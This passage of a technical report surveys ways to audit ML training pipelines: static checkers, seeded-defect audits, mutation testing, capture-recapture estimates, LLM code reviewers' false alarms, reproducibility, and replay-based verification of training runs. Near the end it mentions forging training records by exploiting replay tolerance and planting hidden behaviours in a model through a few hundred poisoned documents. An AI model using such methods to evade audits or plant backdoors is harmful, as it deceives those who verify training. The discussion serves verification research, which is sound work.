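*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that only reads code. It checks for 66 patterns of faulty method, each with a question that a small language model answers about one file. One pattern is using test data to compute the averages for scaling the inputs. Another is accepting a random seed but never using it, which the tool found in published code for generating speech.

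A larger model wrote 50 short programs with 148 planted faults, and scicode-lint found about 126 of them (85.1%). Only 58% of its reports were correct. It did worse on code from published research. In 45 files from papers that Samsonau hadn't used to improve the tool, a language model acting as judge accepted 54% of the reports overall, but only 11% of those about training. At that rate, a reviewer would read about eight false alarms for every real training fault.

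The tool also missed some kinds of fault completely. On hand-labelled notebooks, it caught every case in which test data leaked in through input preparation, but none of the cases in which the same data appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Tool | What it needs | Faults tested | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | A training run, and recordings of trusted ones | 20 real | 18 | 2 |
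| TTrace | One step of a distributed run and of a single-chip version | 11 real | 11 | 0 |
| torchtest2 | A model and one batch | 2,561 inserted | about 2,000 | about 560 |
| torchtest2 | A model and one batch | 5 real, chosen as within its reach | 5 | 0 |
| scicode-lint | The text of one file | 148 planted | about 126 | about 22 |

These rates can't be used to rank the tools, because each tool was tested on a different set of faults. TTrace's perfect score covers only distributed training, and scicode-lint could not find a fault in a chip.

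### The ceiling on reading

A reviewer who only reads can't find a defect that isn't visible in her materials. If a share $v$ of the defects is visible there, and she finds a share $d$ of the visible ones, her detection rate is

$$D = v \times d \le v$$

The 88 cases give a rough idea of $v$. If she has only the company's own code, $v$ is at most 0.32, so finding 80% of the visible faults would give her a detection rate of at most 26%. If she also has the framework's code, $v$ is at most 0.64 and her detection rate at most 51%, assuming she is equally thorough with far more code. Even if she had all the source code, she couldn't find the 12% of faults that come from hardware by reading it.

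The real ceiling is probably lower, because some faults in her files can't be seen by reading them. The shapes of two arrays often don't appear in the code that compares them, and whether gradient accumulation goes wrong depends on how long the answers are. She could check either in a minute by running one batch.

Checking a pipeline by running it has limits too, since a check needs a rule for what should happen. By design, TrainCheck doesn't cover choices such as the learning rate, so it wouldn't report a rate of 0.0002 where the company had planned 0.00002. None of these tools would flag the chatbot's 20-word filter either, because the filter works as coded. To see that it removes nearly every "I don't know", someone has to read the data and know what the company wants the chatbot to do.

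A measure of reviewability should state whether reviewers could run anything, and give separate detection rates for reading alone, reading and running one batch, and reading and doing a short training run. It also helps to separate the reviewer's skill from the limit on what reading can reveal. Suppose a pipeline has 20 known defects, 10 of them visible in the files, and a reader finds 8. She found 40% of all the defects, but 80% of those she could have found by reading. More time to read could reveal at most 2 more, while running the code might reveal some of the other 10.

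## Seeded-defect audits

Calculating a reviewer's detection rate requires knowing how many defects there were to find, and that number is unknown for a working pipeline. An auditor can instead insert known faults, called seeded defects, and count how many the reviewers report. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs to keep programmers alert, inspired by a radar system that occasionally showed its operators artificial aircraft. Most of the evidence on how well reviewers find planted bugs still comes from ordinary software, not training code.

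### Running an audit

Suppose the company behind the billing chatbot has four such pipelines, for billing, delivery, returns and technical support, and eight engineers who review them. An audit could go like this:

1. The auditor chooses fault types from records of real faults, such as the company's bug reports or the 88 silent errors behind TrainCheck. Faults that crash the run are no use, because anyone who runs the code will find them.
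2. The auditor inserts five faults into a copy of each pipeline, 20 in all, and writes down the location and effect of each one before any review starts. A second copy of each pipeline gets only harmless edits, so that a recent edit is not a clue in itself.
3. The auditor trains the model several times with each fault and several times without it, and replaces any fault that has no detectable effect.
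4. Each reviewer gets all four pipelines, two with seeded faults and two without. Nobody sees two versions of the same pipeline.
5. The reviewers know that some copies contain seeded faults, but not which copies or how many faults. They have two hours for each pipeline and the same tools.
6. Someone who doesn't know who wrote each report compares it with the auditor's list, and scores detections, locations and false alarms separately.

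The auditor adds no defects to the "clean" copies, but they may still contain real faults. The auditor therefore needs to check any report that matches no seeded defect, preferably by running the code, before counting it as a false alarm.

Each reviewer can find up to 10 seeded defects. Suppose one reviewer submits 14 reports. Seven match seeded defects, though one of those gives the wrong line. Another three describe real faults that nobody knew about, and the other four are false alarms. Her detection rate is 70%, or 60% if the location has to be right, and 29% of her reports are false alarms. Only the clean copies can reveal that a reviewer calls every pipeline faulty, because such a reviewer would be right about every seeded copy.

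These scores probably flatter the reviewers, who are expecting faults and meet far more of them in two hours than they usually would.

Automatic checks can also audit themselves. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that does this when validating the training of language models. A check that compares numbers has to tolerate some rounding error. If that tolerance could hide a real fault, the check inserts the fault into a copy of its own input, and it passes the pipeline only if it catches the fault. A check that can't complete its comparison reports an inconclusive result, never a pass. The same rule would suit human reviewers, since a file that a reviewer had no time to open shouldn't count as free of faults.

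### Testing whether a fault changes the model

The third step, repeated training, borrows from mutation testing. In ordinary software, a tool makes many slightly changed versions of a program, called mutants. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. A test suite that kills few mutants is probably weak. Mutation testing measures the quality of tests, but an auditor can use the same mutants as seeded defects for reviewers.

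Training complicates this, because a mutant's model can differ from the original's by chance. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, solve the problem with a statistical test. Their tool trains the original program 20 times and the mutant 20 times, and measures the accuracy of all 40 models on the same test data. The mutant counts as killed if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) and is also at least half a standard deviation:

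$$d = \frac{|\bar A_{\text{original}} - \bar A_{\text{mutant}}|}{s} \ge 0.5$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average accuracy over the runs and $s$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same program.

Suppose the original billing chatbot answers 80.0% of test questions correctly on average, a version with a seeded fault answers 79.2%, and runs of either version vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then $d = 0.8$. With 20 runs of each, an ordinary t-test gives a $p$ of about 0.02, so the fault counts. With five runs of each and the same averages, $p$ is about 0.24, and the auditor would discard a fault that does make the chatbot worse. Even 20 runs of each can be too few. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, the test would reach significance only about a third of the time.

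Humbatova and colleagues took their mutations from three studies of real faults in deep learning. They excluded faults that crash the program, derived 35 kinds of change from the rest, and built 24 of them into the tool. The changes include giving training examples wrong labels, deleting data, lowering the learning rate and replacing the loss function. For changes that come in degrees, the tool searches for the smallest one with a detectable effect. It might delete 99% of the data, then 50%, then 25%, halving the range each time. This search is useful for an audit because it produces faults that matter but aren't obvious in the results.

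The researchers tried the tool on five small models, which recognised digits and speakers, recommended films, steered a simulated car and estimated where an eye was looking. This took 670 versions of the programs and 13,400 training runs. Lowering the learning rate detectably affected the digit model across 81% of the range of settings, but didn't detectably affect the speaker model at any setting. Removing the validation data, which engineers use to monitor training, had no detectable effect on any of the five models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a fault that damaged one pipeline will affect another.

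The company's audit takes 480 training runs, 20 for each of the 20 seeds and 20 for each of the four original pipelines. That may be feasible for a small fine-tuning job but not for a large language model. The auditor also needs a measure of each behaviour that matters, because accuracy might not change if a fault sends the chatbot's reasoning to the grader or if a filter removes the "I don't know" answers. It is best to choose these measures in advance. With ten independent measures and a significance threshold of 0.05 for each, a harmless edit has a 40% chance of appearing to change at least one.

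### Whether seeded faults behave like real ones

An auditor could use real faults instead of artificial ones, but real faults are hard to find in usable form. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite earlier work in which only about 3% of the deep learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow could be reproduced. They collected 86 faults that still ran and had a known fix, and compared them with artificial faults inserted into the fixed versions.

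They trained each version five times. For every test input $t$, they computed the share of runs in which the fixed model was right and the faulty one was wrong. Call this $m_t$ for the artificial fault and $f_t$ for the real one. Two scores compare them:

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t m_t} \qquad\qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, f_t)}$$

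For example, the artificial fault might cause errors on three test questions in 80%, 40% and 0% of runs, and the real fault in 60%, 80% and 100%. The coupling is then (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.83, because the real fault causes most of the errors that the artificial one does. The overlap is only 1.0/2.6 = 0.38, because the real fault also causes many that the artificial one doesn't.

The 86 faults showed the same pattern. For most of DeepCrime's kinds of change, the median coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6, while the median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Some of this agreement probably comes from run-to-run variation, since two runs of a correct program also disagree on borderline inputs. DeepCrime's faults still resembled real ones more closely than those another tool made by altering a trained model's weights. Artificial faults resembled real ones less when the real fault was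 in the data.

One reason for the mismatch may be that real mistakes come in groups. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while a real faulty program may have, say, both the wrong loss function and the wrong activation function. An auditor can apply several changes to the same copy, or restore a real fault from the company's history by undoing its fix.

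Ahmed and colleagues compared how faults affect trained models, not how easily a reader can spot them. Mislabelling 5% of the training data and typing the wrong learning rate could produce equally bad models, but a reviewer might notice the wrong learning rate in seconds and never open the data.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Seeds can also help estimate how many real faults are in a pipeline. Software engineers credit this method to Harlan Mills of IBM, who described it in 1972. Suppose an auditor inserts $S = 20$ faults and reviewers find $s = 12$ of them, along with $u = 9$ real faults that nobody had inserted. If real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones, the reviewers have found the same share of both:

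$$\frac{u}{U} \approx \frac{s}{S} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat U = \frac{u}{s/S} = \frac{9}{0.6} = 15$$

The estimate is that the pipeline had 15 real faults, so six are still there.

Twelve out of 20 is a small sample, though. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range on a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

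With $\hat p = 0.6$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faults found is about 39% to 78%. Dividing the 9 real faults found by each end gives a total of roughly 12 to 23, so about 3 to 14 could remain. Allowing for luck in how many real faults the reviewers find widens the range for the total to about 9 to 26. A company could not conclude from this audit whether its pipeline was nearly free of faults.

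More seeds would make the estimate more precise. If reviewers found 48 of 80, the first range would narrow to between 13 and 18. But 80 faults would interfere with each other in a 200-line training loop, so the auditor would have to spread them over several copies and give each copy to different reviewers.

The estimate also depends on checking the nine reports. If three of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 15 to 10.

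### Two reviewers and no seeds

Two people who review the same pipeline separately can estimate how many defects it contains without seeding any. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) explains that the software version uses the number of defects each reviewer found and the number both found.

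Suppose one reviewer finds 10 real faults and the other finds 8, and 5 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 5 of the first reviewer's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If she found 8 faults at that rate, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{10 \times 8}{5} = 16$$

Together they found 10 + 8 − 5 = 13 different faults, so about three remain.

The method takes little effort, needs no training runs to confirm seeds, and works on a single pipeline. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) contrasts it with a method that needs data from several items but doesn't need to know which defects both inspectors found. However, the estimate is sensitive to how many faults the inspectors have in common. It would be 20 with 4 faults in common and about 13 with 6. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says that suitable estimates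 require at least four inspectors.

The reviewers also have to work independently. If they discuss the code or run the same automatic checker, they will share more findings and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the files between them, they will have no findings in common, and the formula will divide by zero. Two copies of the same language model are a poor choice of reviewers because they are likely to miss the same things.

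### When some faults are harder to find

Mills's estimate and the two-reviewer estimate both assume that faults are equally easy to find. For Mills's method, this means real faults must be as easy to find as seeded ones. If reviewers find 60% of the seeds and nine real faults, the method estimates 15 real faults in total. But if those nine are only 30% of the real faults, the true total is 30.

The two-reviewer method has no seeds, but it fails in a similar way. Suppose a pipeline has 10 easy faults, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 9 + 1 = 10. The expected number in common is

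$$10 \times 0.9^2 + 10 \times 0.1^2 = 8.2$$

and the estimate is about 10 × 10/8.2 ≈ 12, when the true number is 20. Both reviewers have found nearly all the easy faults, and their agreement makes it look as though little is left. Differences in skill between the two reviewers do no such harm, as long as each is equally likely to find every fault.

Silent training defects vary greatly in how easy they are to find, and some aren't visible in the company's files. If two reviewers see only those files, their estimate will leave out these defects. Neither seeding defects nor comparing two reviewers' findings gives a reliable estimate for defects that somebody has deliberately concealed.

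One remedy is to estimate each type of fault separately. Suppose that 10 of the 20 seeds were in the code and 10 in the data recipe, and that reviewers found 9 and 3 of them. They also found 3 real faults in the code and 6 in the data. The separate estimates are 3/0.9 ≈ 3 and 6/0.3 = 20, for a total of 23 instead of 15. This estimate is better but noisier. The 95% interval for 3 out of 10 is 11% to 60%, so the number of data faults could be from 10 to 56.

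With more reviewers, the calculation can allow for differences between faults. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts capture-recapture methods by whether they let faults differ in difficulty, reviewers differ in skill, both or neither. A popular method for faults of unequal difficulty is the jackknife, which in its simplest form is

$$\hat N = D + f_1\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

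where $k$ is the number of reviewers, $D$ is the number of different faults they found, and $f_1$ is the number that only one of them found. If four reviewers find 14 faults, and 6 of those have only one finder, the estimate is 14 + 6 × 3/4 = 18.5. Many faults with a single finder suggest that others have had no finder at all.

### People and models on inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could help people check code written by ChatGPT. This OpenAI study is one of the most careful tests of reviewers on inserted bugs, although it used ordinary Python and models that are now old. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. The researchers could then score reviews against these descriptions. The contractors also had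 access to a model reviewer and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took about 50 minutes per answer. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to write reviews, reviewed the same code. Raters who didn't know the source of each review judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug and whether it invented problems.

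Both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of some libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. They say some people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to paid reviewers of this kind, not to experts.

Raters preferred the models' reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more serious on average. Most of CriticGPT's training data also came from code with inserted bugs, which may have given it an advantage on that set. The natural bugs weren't a fair sample either, because they included only bugs that a contractor had already noticed.

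Longer reviews caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it, they often deleted comments but added them less often. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Their reviews were also more thorough than those of contractors without help.

CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless", and most of those examples weren't code. This shows that people miss faults in data recipes too, but we can't calculate a detection rate for the raters or the model without a count of all the errors in those examples.

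### Correct code that models reject

Later studies have looked more closely at false alarms, again with ordinary code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one. Five models read the requirement and one solution, and judged whether the code met the requirement without running it. In the simplest version they answered only yes or no, while in the fullest they also had to explain and fix any problem.

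The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks.

| Model | Faulty code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Faulty code rejected, with explanation and fix | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.6% | 26.2% | 99.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% | 25.6% | 94.5% | 34.1% |
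| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% | 35.9% | 95.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 57.3% | 93.9% | 84.1% |

Results on faulty programs alone overstate how well models review code and how much asking for explanations helps, because models can also reject many correct programs. With the fullest instructions, Llama rejected 94% of faulty programs but also 84% of correct ones, so its verdict was almost worthless. On another set of tasks, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to 0, but raised the number of correct ones it rejected from 184 to 451.

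In 48% of the wrong rejections, the model's main complaint was that the program's logic was wrong, and it often gave no example of an input on which the program would fail. The models rarely objected to style. In another 14%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the task. A reviewer of training code could easily do the same, such as by insisting that a loss weight every conversation equally when the company wants to weight every word equally.

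False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Half the programs in this test were faulty, and 79% of the HumanEval programs that Claude rejected when answering with a plain yes or no were in fact faulty. If 5 of every 100 changes to a pipeline had a fault, the same model would flag about 4.9 of those 5 and 24.9 of the 95 sound changes, so 16% of its flags would be right. An audit should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so readers can work out what share of flags would be right at the fault rate in their own code.

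High detection rates on short programs may not carry over to large ones. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 on three kinds of buggy code: beginners' mistakes, textbook security flaws, and real bugs from large projects such as OpenSSL and the Python library NumPy. The models found nearly all the beginners' mistakes but did worse on complex security flaws and large projects. For one NumPy bug, the prompt named the function to examine and a further prompt supplied a relevant test, which is help that a reviewer of a whole pipeline doesn't get. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

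### How many false alarms to accept

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model reviewer that checks every code change proposed at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the change.

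They deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

$$P \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1 - P) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the comment is right, $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the loss it would then prevent, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the effort of checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the extra harm if it is wrong. Suppose a typical bug wastes two hours, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does another 20 minutes' worth of harm. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 21% sure. But if a silent defect would waste a training run worth 10,000 minutes of an engineer's time, the threshold drops to 0.3%. A reviewer tuned for everyday code will probably comment too rarely when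 auditing a training pipeline.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures only roughly indicate how many comments are useful, because an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They also don't include the bugs that the reviewer missed.

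Trębacz and colleagues measured what the code reviewer missed by testing it on problems that an earlier model had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small computing budget, it found a large share of the serious ones, and more in human-written code than in Codex's. But the test contained only problems that had already been found, and models from the same company may well detect the same kinds of bug easily, as in the example of the 10 easy and 10 hard faults. The true detection rate could therefore be much lower. Seeded defects would avoid this problem, provided that the auditor doesn't choose them with the same model's help.

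### Results from training code

Wen and colleagues at Amazon have come closest to auditing real code for training language models. In September and October 2026, they checked 13 combinations of five recent models and three training frameworks. A coding agent chose which checks to run, but fixed rules determined whether each one passed. A second agent then reconstructed every finding from the raw records, and a person confirmed it.

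They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Some of the checks amount to small seeded tests. For example, before loading a model's weights, the system fills every position with an invalid value, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to see. To test whether the framework saves a model correctly, the system trains it for one step with a learning rate of zero and checks that the saved weights are identical to the originals.

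The 61 problems show that silent defects are common in widely used training code, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many problems the system missed. A second team could help estimate that number by checking the same 13 combinations independently. If it found 50 problems, 40 of them among Amazon's 61, the estimated total would be 61 × 50/40 ≈ 76. The two teams would have found 71 of these, leaving about five undetected. That estimate would be too low if both teams compared the frameworks with the same reference code, since neither would notice a fault that the framework and the reference share.

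## Reproducibility and determinism

Seeded-defect audits and most automatic checks require rerunning the pipeline. What a reviewer can learn from a rerun depends on who can do it and how closely the new model matches the old one.

### Three kinds of reproducibility

A pipeline is rerunnable if someone other than its developers can start it and get a trained model. Its reruns are similar if the models agree statistically, for instance if their accuracies differ by at most half a percentage point. Its reruns are identical if they produce exactly the same weights, a property called bitwise reproducibility.

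Researchers define "reproducibility" differently. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) use "replicability" for an exact repeat and "reproducibility" for a looser one that leads to the same qualitative result. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) use "determinism" for identical results on one machine and "reproducibility" for identical results on different kinds of hardware.

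Whether an outsider can rerun a pipeline depends first on what the developers share. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels: a written description alone, a description with code, a description with data, and all three. It cites earlier findings that only a third of researchers share their data and even fewer share their code. Sharing all three may still not be enough for the billing chatbot, because its grader is another language model. If another company owns that model and retires it, nobody can rerun the reinforcement learning.

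In *Model Training as Code*, Barlow describes Savanna, the system that the German company Aleph Alpha uses to train its models. Savanna is built to make reruns easy, and an engineer can start the whole pipeline with one click. Each run is self-contained, using one saved version of the code and stored data and models that nobody can alter. Savanna links all of these to the resulting checkpoint, so an engineer can look up which models were trained on a given dataset. A small version of the pipeline runs in under five minutes to test proposed changes. A larger one runs every night and passes only if the model improves measurably on the company's tests.

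Barlow considers past runs reproducible because the code that produced them is still available, but doesn't claim that a rerun gives the same weights. A one-click rerun may not repeat a run's whole history either. During the company's latest large pretraining run, engineers resumed training several times to adjust the setup as interim test results came in. To repeat that run, someone would need every version of the setup and the step at which each took effect.

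### Where the differences come from

Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and, in many models, switch off random parts of the network at each step. A fixed seed produces the same numbers every time, but only on the same kind of chip. As Donaghy and colleagues point out, an ordinary processor (CPU), an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed. The order of the data usually also changes with the number of chips sharing the work.

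Fixing all the random numbers still leaves differences in rounding. Computers often store numbers in a 32-bit format called float32, which keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100 million, it can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 changes nothing:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

The two lines contain the same three numbers in a different order. In training, the differences are usually far smaller than this, but sums occur in each layer of the model, in the loss and in the gradients. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads. If each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on timing, and two runs on the same chip can give different results.

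A program can force a fixed order of operations on one type of chip, but another type may divide the work differently. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they compute $a \times b + c$. Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same deterministic program on two machines and got different learning curves.

Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to small differences, because the model's own behaviour determines what it learns from next. If rounding changes one word in the billing chatbot's answer, the grader may give a different score, which changes the next update to the model. Often one program generates the answers while another updates the weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a large gap between the probabilities that two such programs compute for the same model, and attributes part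 of it to the programs splitting the model across different numbers of chips.

### How much the models differ

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, isolated the effect of addition order. They trained a small graph network, a type of model for linked data, to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven categories. The only possible source of variation between runs was one operation that adds numbers in no fixed order. The 1,000 runs, each making ten passes over the data, produced 1,000 different sets of weights, although all the models reached similar losses.

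Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of variation, changing only the initial weights, only the data order, only the GPU library's rounding, and so on. Each source produced nearly the same spread. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points, and two models from the same group of 100 disagreed on about 10.6% of the test images.

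They then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. In one run they changed a single weight by the smallest amount that the number format allows, which is like changing −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes over the data, one model had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. Both ended at about 90%. When they repeated this with a different weight each time, the models varied about as much as when they changed all the seeds. Training magnifies any difference, however small, so removing one source of variation helps little while another remains. (Linear models, like the earlier complaint predictor, don't behave this way.)

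Fixing the seeds alone had a limited effect in another experiment. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained an image model 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of accuracy with the same seeds was 74% of that with different seeds, so about 55% of the variance ($0.74^2$) remained after they had fixed every seed.

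The largest of these studies is Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, published this October. They ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 runs, on models that classify images or forecast time series such as electricity data. Of the 122 distributions of final scores, 71 differed detectably from a bell curve. The difference was substantial in 39, nearly all of them in forecasting. On average, 2.8% of forecasting runs were unusually bad, compared with 1.0% of image runs. At the forecasting rate, a team that trains its model ten times has only a 25% chance of seeing at least one unusually bad run.

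The spread across seeds also depends on when training stops. One image model's accuracy spanned 11 percentage points after 10 passes through the data but only 1.2 after 200. One forecasting model's range of errors instead tripled between the first pass and the tenth. Model size had no consistent effect. Coakley and Gundersen varied only the seeds, on fixed software and hardware, so their results don't include variation from rounding or from moving to another machine.

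Whether reruns count as similar depends on what the reviewer measures. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on one image in ten. Coakley and Gundersen cite experiments by Pham and colleagues in which differences in software and hardware execution changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, found the same pattern in networks with only one or two hidden units. Pairs trained on the same artificial data had equal average losses but made different predictions on individual examples. Snapp and Shamir explain that training can reach several equally good solutions, and that more data doesn't remove the differences between them.

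For the billing chatbot, ten training runs could produce models with the same average helpfulness score, while only six correctly output "I don't know" when asked about a certain refund rule. These experiments used small models, mostly trained from scratch, so the figures may not apply to fine-tuning a large language model.

### What a reviewer can do with a rerun

Reruns only need to be similar, not identical, to test a reviewer's forecast. If the reviewer predicts that the chatbot will write longer answers than the original model, someone can train it ten times with different seeds and compare the lengths. This is a better test than repeating one run exactly, because some behaviours appear in one run and vanish on retraining, so a forecast that comes true with only one seed is weak evidence about the pipeline.

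If rerunning the training gives identical weights, an outsider can confirm that the reviewed code and data produced the released model. The outsider compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the weights and would almost certainly differ if even one weight changed. This check doesn't work when honest reruns also give different weights, because a mismatch then wouldn't reveal that the company had shown the reviewer a clean dataset and trained on another.

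Engineers can also use identical reruns to check that tidying the code didn't change what it does. If they split a long function in two and rename its variables, retraining should produce exactly the same weights. The test is strict, since even a harmless change in the order in which numbers are added would fail it. Identical reruns also help with debugging. An engineer who notices that a chatbot has started promising refunds can replay the same training steps from an earlier checkpoint to reproduce the change.

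Even when reruns are identical, measuring the effect of a real change takes several runs of each version. Suppose an engineer raises the filter's threshold from 20 words to 21, retrains once with the same seed, and finds that accuracy has risen by 0.2 points. The new threshold has altered the training data, and Summers and Dinneen's one-weight experiment suggests that any alteration can produce a difference of this size.

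### Checking a run by replaying it

In a method called proof-of-learning, the trainer saves checkpoints during the run. A verifier repeats some of the training between checkpoints and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. The comparison has to tolerate differences caused by hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that several research teams have shown that a dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance to forge a record.

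Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. Two chips' results normally differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually makes them equal. Rounding fails when the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as when 2.4999 and 2.5001 are rounded to whole numbers and become 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded any result near a boundary, and the auditor copies that choice.

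The auditor then repeats the training and compares hashes of the weights. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare their halfway checkpoints, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a hash for each of the billing chatbot's 1,125 steps, they would need at most 11 comparisons to find the step where the runs diverged.

Srivastava and colleagues' method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for an image model and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The method trained and audited an image model in about 6 seconds per step. A cryptographic proof, which needs no trusted auditor, took 22 minutes for one step of the same model.

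The method requires the auditor to repeat the whole run and have access to the data and weights. Srivastava and colleagues haven't adapted it to training spread over many chips. A dishonest trainer could choose some of the roundings to its own advantage. They argue that this isn't enough freedom to plant a chosen behaviour, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

OPEN-1B applies exact replay to a larger model. Its developer, Gensyn, is building a network that pools GPUs from many owners, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of checking. The model has 1.6 billion weights, and Gensyn trained it for 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. The software adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip, and the order of the data doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. Gensyn published the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone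 can replay a step on a single computer, even an Apple laptop, and compare the result bit for bit.

Replaying the whole run this way is impractical. At the speed that Donaghy and colleagues report, one of Gensyn's GPUs would take about 15 minutes per step. The run used about 400 billion tokens at 4.7 million per step, so replaying its roughly 85,000 steps would take 2.4 years. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. They would have to check nearly every step, because a few hundred harmful documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour and could fit into very few steps. If 10 steps used undisclosed data and volunteers replayed a random tenth of the run, the probability of missing all 10 would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

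Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from the model. It shows that training used the published data, but someone still has to find any problems in that data. The audit would also miss a silent defect in the library that does the arithmetic, which is Gensyn's own proprietary product, because every volunteer's computer would reproduce the defect exactly.

### The cost of identical weights

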